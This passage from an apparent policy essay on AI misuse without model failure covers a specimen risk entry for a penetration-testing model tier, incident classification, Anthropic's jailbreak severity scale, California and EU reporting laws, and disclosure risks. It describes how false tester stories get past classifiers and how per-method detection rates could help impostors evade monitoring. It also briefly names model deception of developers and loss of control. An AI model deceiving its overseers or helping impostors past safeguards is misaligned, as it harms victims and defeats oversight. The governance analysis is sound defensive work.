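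In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol even where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". This helps against careless liars, who leave contradictions for the model to notice, but not against a liar whose context contains no signs of harm. OpenAI could make the claim informative by reporting how many of its test scenarios contained such signs and how the model did on matched scenarios without them.

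### A specimen entry

The entry below is for an imaginary hosted model with a restricted tier for security testing. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3 of the model, restricted tier only, from the release date until the next review |
| Permitted use | Testing networks and applications for weaknesses, and showing that an attack would work, with the owner's consent |
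| Permitted users | Named staff of organisations that have passed identity and purpose checks |
| Evidence of authority | The owner of each live system confirms the test, using contact details that the developer found independently |
| Foreseeable misuse | Forged or coerced confirmations, dishonest staff, stolen or resold accounts, and testers who use what they learn on one job to attack somebody else |
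| Expected use | 20,000 testing projects a year |
| Estimated misuse | 5 to 40 dishonest projects a year, of which monitoring stops 30% to 60% before any harm |
| Estimated harm | 0.3 to 4.2 break-ins a year, including 0.2 to 2.8 that would not happen without the model, for an added loss of $100,000 to $1.4 million |
| Tolerance | An added loss of $2 million a year, and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills more than 50 people |
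| Disaster estimate | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 20,000 a year, based mostly on expert guesses |
| Accepted by | The chief risk officer, by name, who can stop the release, and an outside panel that includes a hospital representative |
| Controls | Owner confirmation, a technical limit on which systems the agent can reach, monitoring across accounts, and human review |
| Reasons to revise | Four known break-ins within 12 months, more than 28,000 projects a year, a kind of misuse not listed above, or an equally capable open model |

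For its lowest estimate, the developer assumes that there are five dishonest projects and that it stops 60% of them, which leaves two. For its highest, it assumes that there are 40 and that it stops 30%, which leaves 28. Each remaining project has a 15% chance of success with the model and would have a 5% chance without it, so the model adds 10 percentage points. If each success causes an average loss of $500,000, the model adds $100,000 of expected loss with two projects and $1.4 million with 28.

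The entry includes the total number of break-ins as well as the number that the model adds, because later events could hardly disprove the second number alone. When a victim reports a break-in, the developer usually can't tell whether it would have happened without the model.

The limit of 28,000 projects also comes from the estimates. At the top of the range, each project adds an average of $70 in expected loss, so the total reaches the $2 million tolerance at about 28,600 projects.

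An entry like this would meet most of the four-part test given earlier for a developer that says its system worked as designed. It doesn't include the comparison with other workable rules, which is too long for a table, so the developer should publish that separately and include the rejected options, such as offering no penetration testing.

### When harm occurs and nothing failed

Suppose a company reports a break-in, and the developer finds that an approved tester used the model for it. The tester had forged the owner's confirmation. The developer should then take four steps:

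1. Classify the incident.
2. Check whether it contradicts the published estimates.
3. Change the rule, the control or the claim, if any of them needs changing.
4. Publish the result.

**Classifying the incident.** The developer applies the three questions used for the recorded cases to each important answer, using the rules in force when the model gave it. If some answers broke the rules, the developer also has an ordinary model failure to fix. The people who wrote the rules shouldn't classify the incident, since the developer may benefit from a finding that nothing failed and its critics from the opposite finding.

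The first practical task is to save the evidence. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic usually deletes conversations after 30 days but can keep them longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty. Otherwise, a victim who takes six weeks to notice a theft may report it after most of the conversations have been deleted. The developer should open an investigation to stop the deletion as soon as it has a plausible report, without waiting for proof that its model was involved.

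**Checking the estimate.** One incident rarely contradicts an estimate. In the specimen, the developer expects 0.3 to 4.2 break-ins a year. If it learns of one in three, because many victims never find out what tools the thief used, it should expect to hear of 0.1 to 1.4 a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of hearing of at least one in the first year is about 10% at the bottom of the range and 75% at the top.

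So one report is compatible with the published range, but it is nearly eight times as likely at the top of the range as at the bottom. The developer should raise its best estimate but can leave the range unchanged. Even at the top of the range, the chance of four or more reports in a year is only about 5%, so if four arrive, the developer should conclude that the range is probably too low, which is why the limit in the specimen is four. But if one gang committed all four break-ins with the same forged letter, the break-ins aren't independent, and the developer has learned more about that letter than about the number of dishonest testers.

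A single incident can still count against other parts of the entry. The list of foreseeable misuse was incomplete if it omitted the thief's method. If the thief stole $40 million, the developer should doubt its estimate of an average loss of $500,000 per theft, because this one costs as much as 80 average ones.

**Deciding what to change.** If the incident fits the estimate and the expected harm is still within the tolerance, the developer may be right to leave its rules alone. That decision will be hard to explain to the victim, but blocking honest testers after every theft also does harm, and the developer supposedly weighed both harms when it set the tolerance. It should still pay the victim any compensation it owes.

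If the estimate was too low but the corrected harm is within the tolerance, the developer has to correct the claim. It has to strengthen the control if the corrected harm exceeds the tolerance. In the specimen, suppose the investigation shows that twice as many forged confirmations get through as the developer thought, so the true range is 10 to 80 dishonest projects a year. The added loss is then $200,000 to $2.8 million, and the top of that range exceeds the tolerance. The developer could strengthen the control by telephoning each owner as well as writing. If no affordable control reduces the harm enough, the developer has to narrow the rule, perhaps by allowing tests only on copies of a system.

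The developer could instead raise the tolerance, which is easier. This is sometimes justified, because the service may have turned out more valuable than expected. But the developer is the party least suited to decide this alone just after an incident. The outside panel that accepted the original figure should have to approve the new one, and the developer should publish the reasons for the change.

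Developers already publish corrections to their cards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later. The change log records the clarification that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 card two days after publication. One correction gives the old and new wording for the setting at which the model did best on a benchmark.

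Developers also announce changes to their rules. In August, for example, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported both how far Anthropic had cut its blocks and which fields it still restricted. These examples don't concern incidents in which nothing failed, but the same format would work. For the forged confirmation, the entry in the change log might read:

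> After an approved user with a forged confirmation broke into a system, we raised our estimate of dishonest testing projects from 5–40 to 10–80 a year. None of the model's answers broke our rules. We now also telephone system owners, which we expect to halve the number of dishonest projects. We will report the measured effect in six months.

The developer should keep the old version of the card online. Otherwise readers can't check whether an incident contradicted the estimate the card gave at the time.

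### What Anthropic's severity scale grades

The closest existing scale for grading such incidents is Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, an early draft that the company published with its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards. Its levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

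- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The combined scores set a minimum level. Graders can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

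Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Misuse without model failure bypasses nothing, so it falls outside the scale for grading jailbreaks. The same lie may therefore be graded in one product and not in another. If a user gets a request for a penetration test past Fable 5's classifiers by telling a false story about a client, the story is a jailbreak, and a fairly serious one if Fable then gives help that other tools don't. It would score high for discoverability, since anybody can think of it. If an approved Mythos user tells the same story, the safeguards allow the help, so there is no jailbreak to grade, although the harm may be just as great.

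A developer that reported only jailbreak scores could therefore improve its record by permitting more uses. Fraud is another gap. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware or other cyber content, so the dating-app case wouldn't get a score even where the model failed.

Parts of the scale would still be useful, since capability gain and breadth mean the same thing whether the attacker used a jailbreak or a lie. But the scale measures how dangerous a technique could be, and an incident report also has to cover what happened, including the number of victims and the size of their losses. Until a broader scale exists, a developer could record such a case as "not a jailbreak", give its scores for capability gain and breadth, and add the losses.

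### Do incident-reporting laws cover these cases?

A developer may have to report an incident to the authorities as well as to the public. OpenAI (2026) said that its Frontier Governance Framework covers incident response and explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Act and the Code have very different thresholds.

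The California law, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Reportable incidents include certain thefts of model weights, certain losses of control, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Only the last category, which doesn't require a malfunction, could cover harm in which nothing failed.

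It does require a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002 would probably not have qualified, because nobody has reported losses on that scale, and people approved the main steps, so a lawyer could argue that there was meaningful oversight. The robbery in the opening example is even further from the threshold.

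The law also requires developers to publish each new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which gives the 2019 intended-use entries some legal force. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that presents a jailbreak result as evidence about all catastrophic misuse should therefore consider whether the wording could mislead.

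In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a provider can't avoid reporting just by showing that its model followed the rules. The definition also covers indirect harm, which is how a model contributes when the person misusing it is the one who harms the victim.

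Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other serious harms. The provider must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. If the misuse involved no model failure, the provider would have to report that no safeguard failed and explain the cause some other way. This is a good reason to have already published an estimate and list of foreseeable misuse.

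One death would fall far short of California's catastrophe category but could trigger a report in Europe. A theft from one company is less certain to trigger one, because the harm to property must be serious, and a copied customer list may not count as harm to property at all. Both duties also depend on what the developer knows. The Code's deadlines start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and victims can seldom provide that information. A developer that waits for outsiders to prove the connection may have little to report, even if its model contributed to a great deal of harm.

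Most misuse of this kind will probably stay below both thresholds. Unless the law changes, the public will learn about it only if developers choose to publish.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

The main objection to publishing is that attackers read model cards too. If a card reveals that the model helps people who plausibly claim to be testers and that monitoring misses half the impostors, more people may try posing as testers. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this concern by giving a technique a lower discoverability score if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential than if it is public.

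How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is. Suppose 100 impostors are divided equally between two false stories, and monitoring catches 90% of those who use the first and 10% of those who use the second, or 50 in all. An attacker would learn little about what to do from the overall 50% rate. If the developer published the rate for each story, all 100 could switch to the second, and monitoring would catch only ten.

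The developer can therefore publish the total range, the tolerance, the general kinds of misuse and the name of whoever accepted the risk. It should give detection rates by method, the signals used in monitoring and the exact wording of sensitive rules to an auditor instead. California's law similarly lets developers redact required documents to protect public safety or their own security, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

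Secrecy is most useful when a fix is on the way. A developer who finds an ordinary jailbreak can reasonably wait a few weeks to publish, until the classifier is repaired. But if an attacker lied to get help that the rules permit, there may be no fix, and waiting for one could mean never publishing. The lie is also rarely much of a secret, because attackers already know they can claim to be security testers.

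Potential victims, however, often don't know the risk exists. A hospital that learns from a model card that impostors forge owners' confirmations can give the developer a named contact and warn its staff to expect calls. It can't do that if only the developer and the impostors know about the forgeries.
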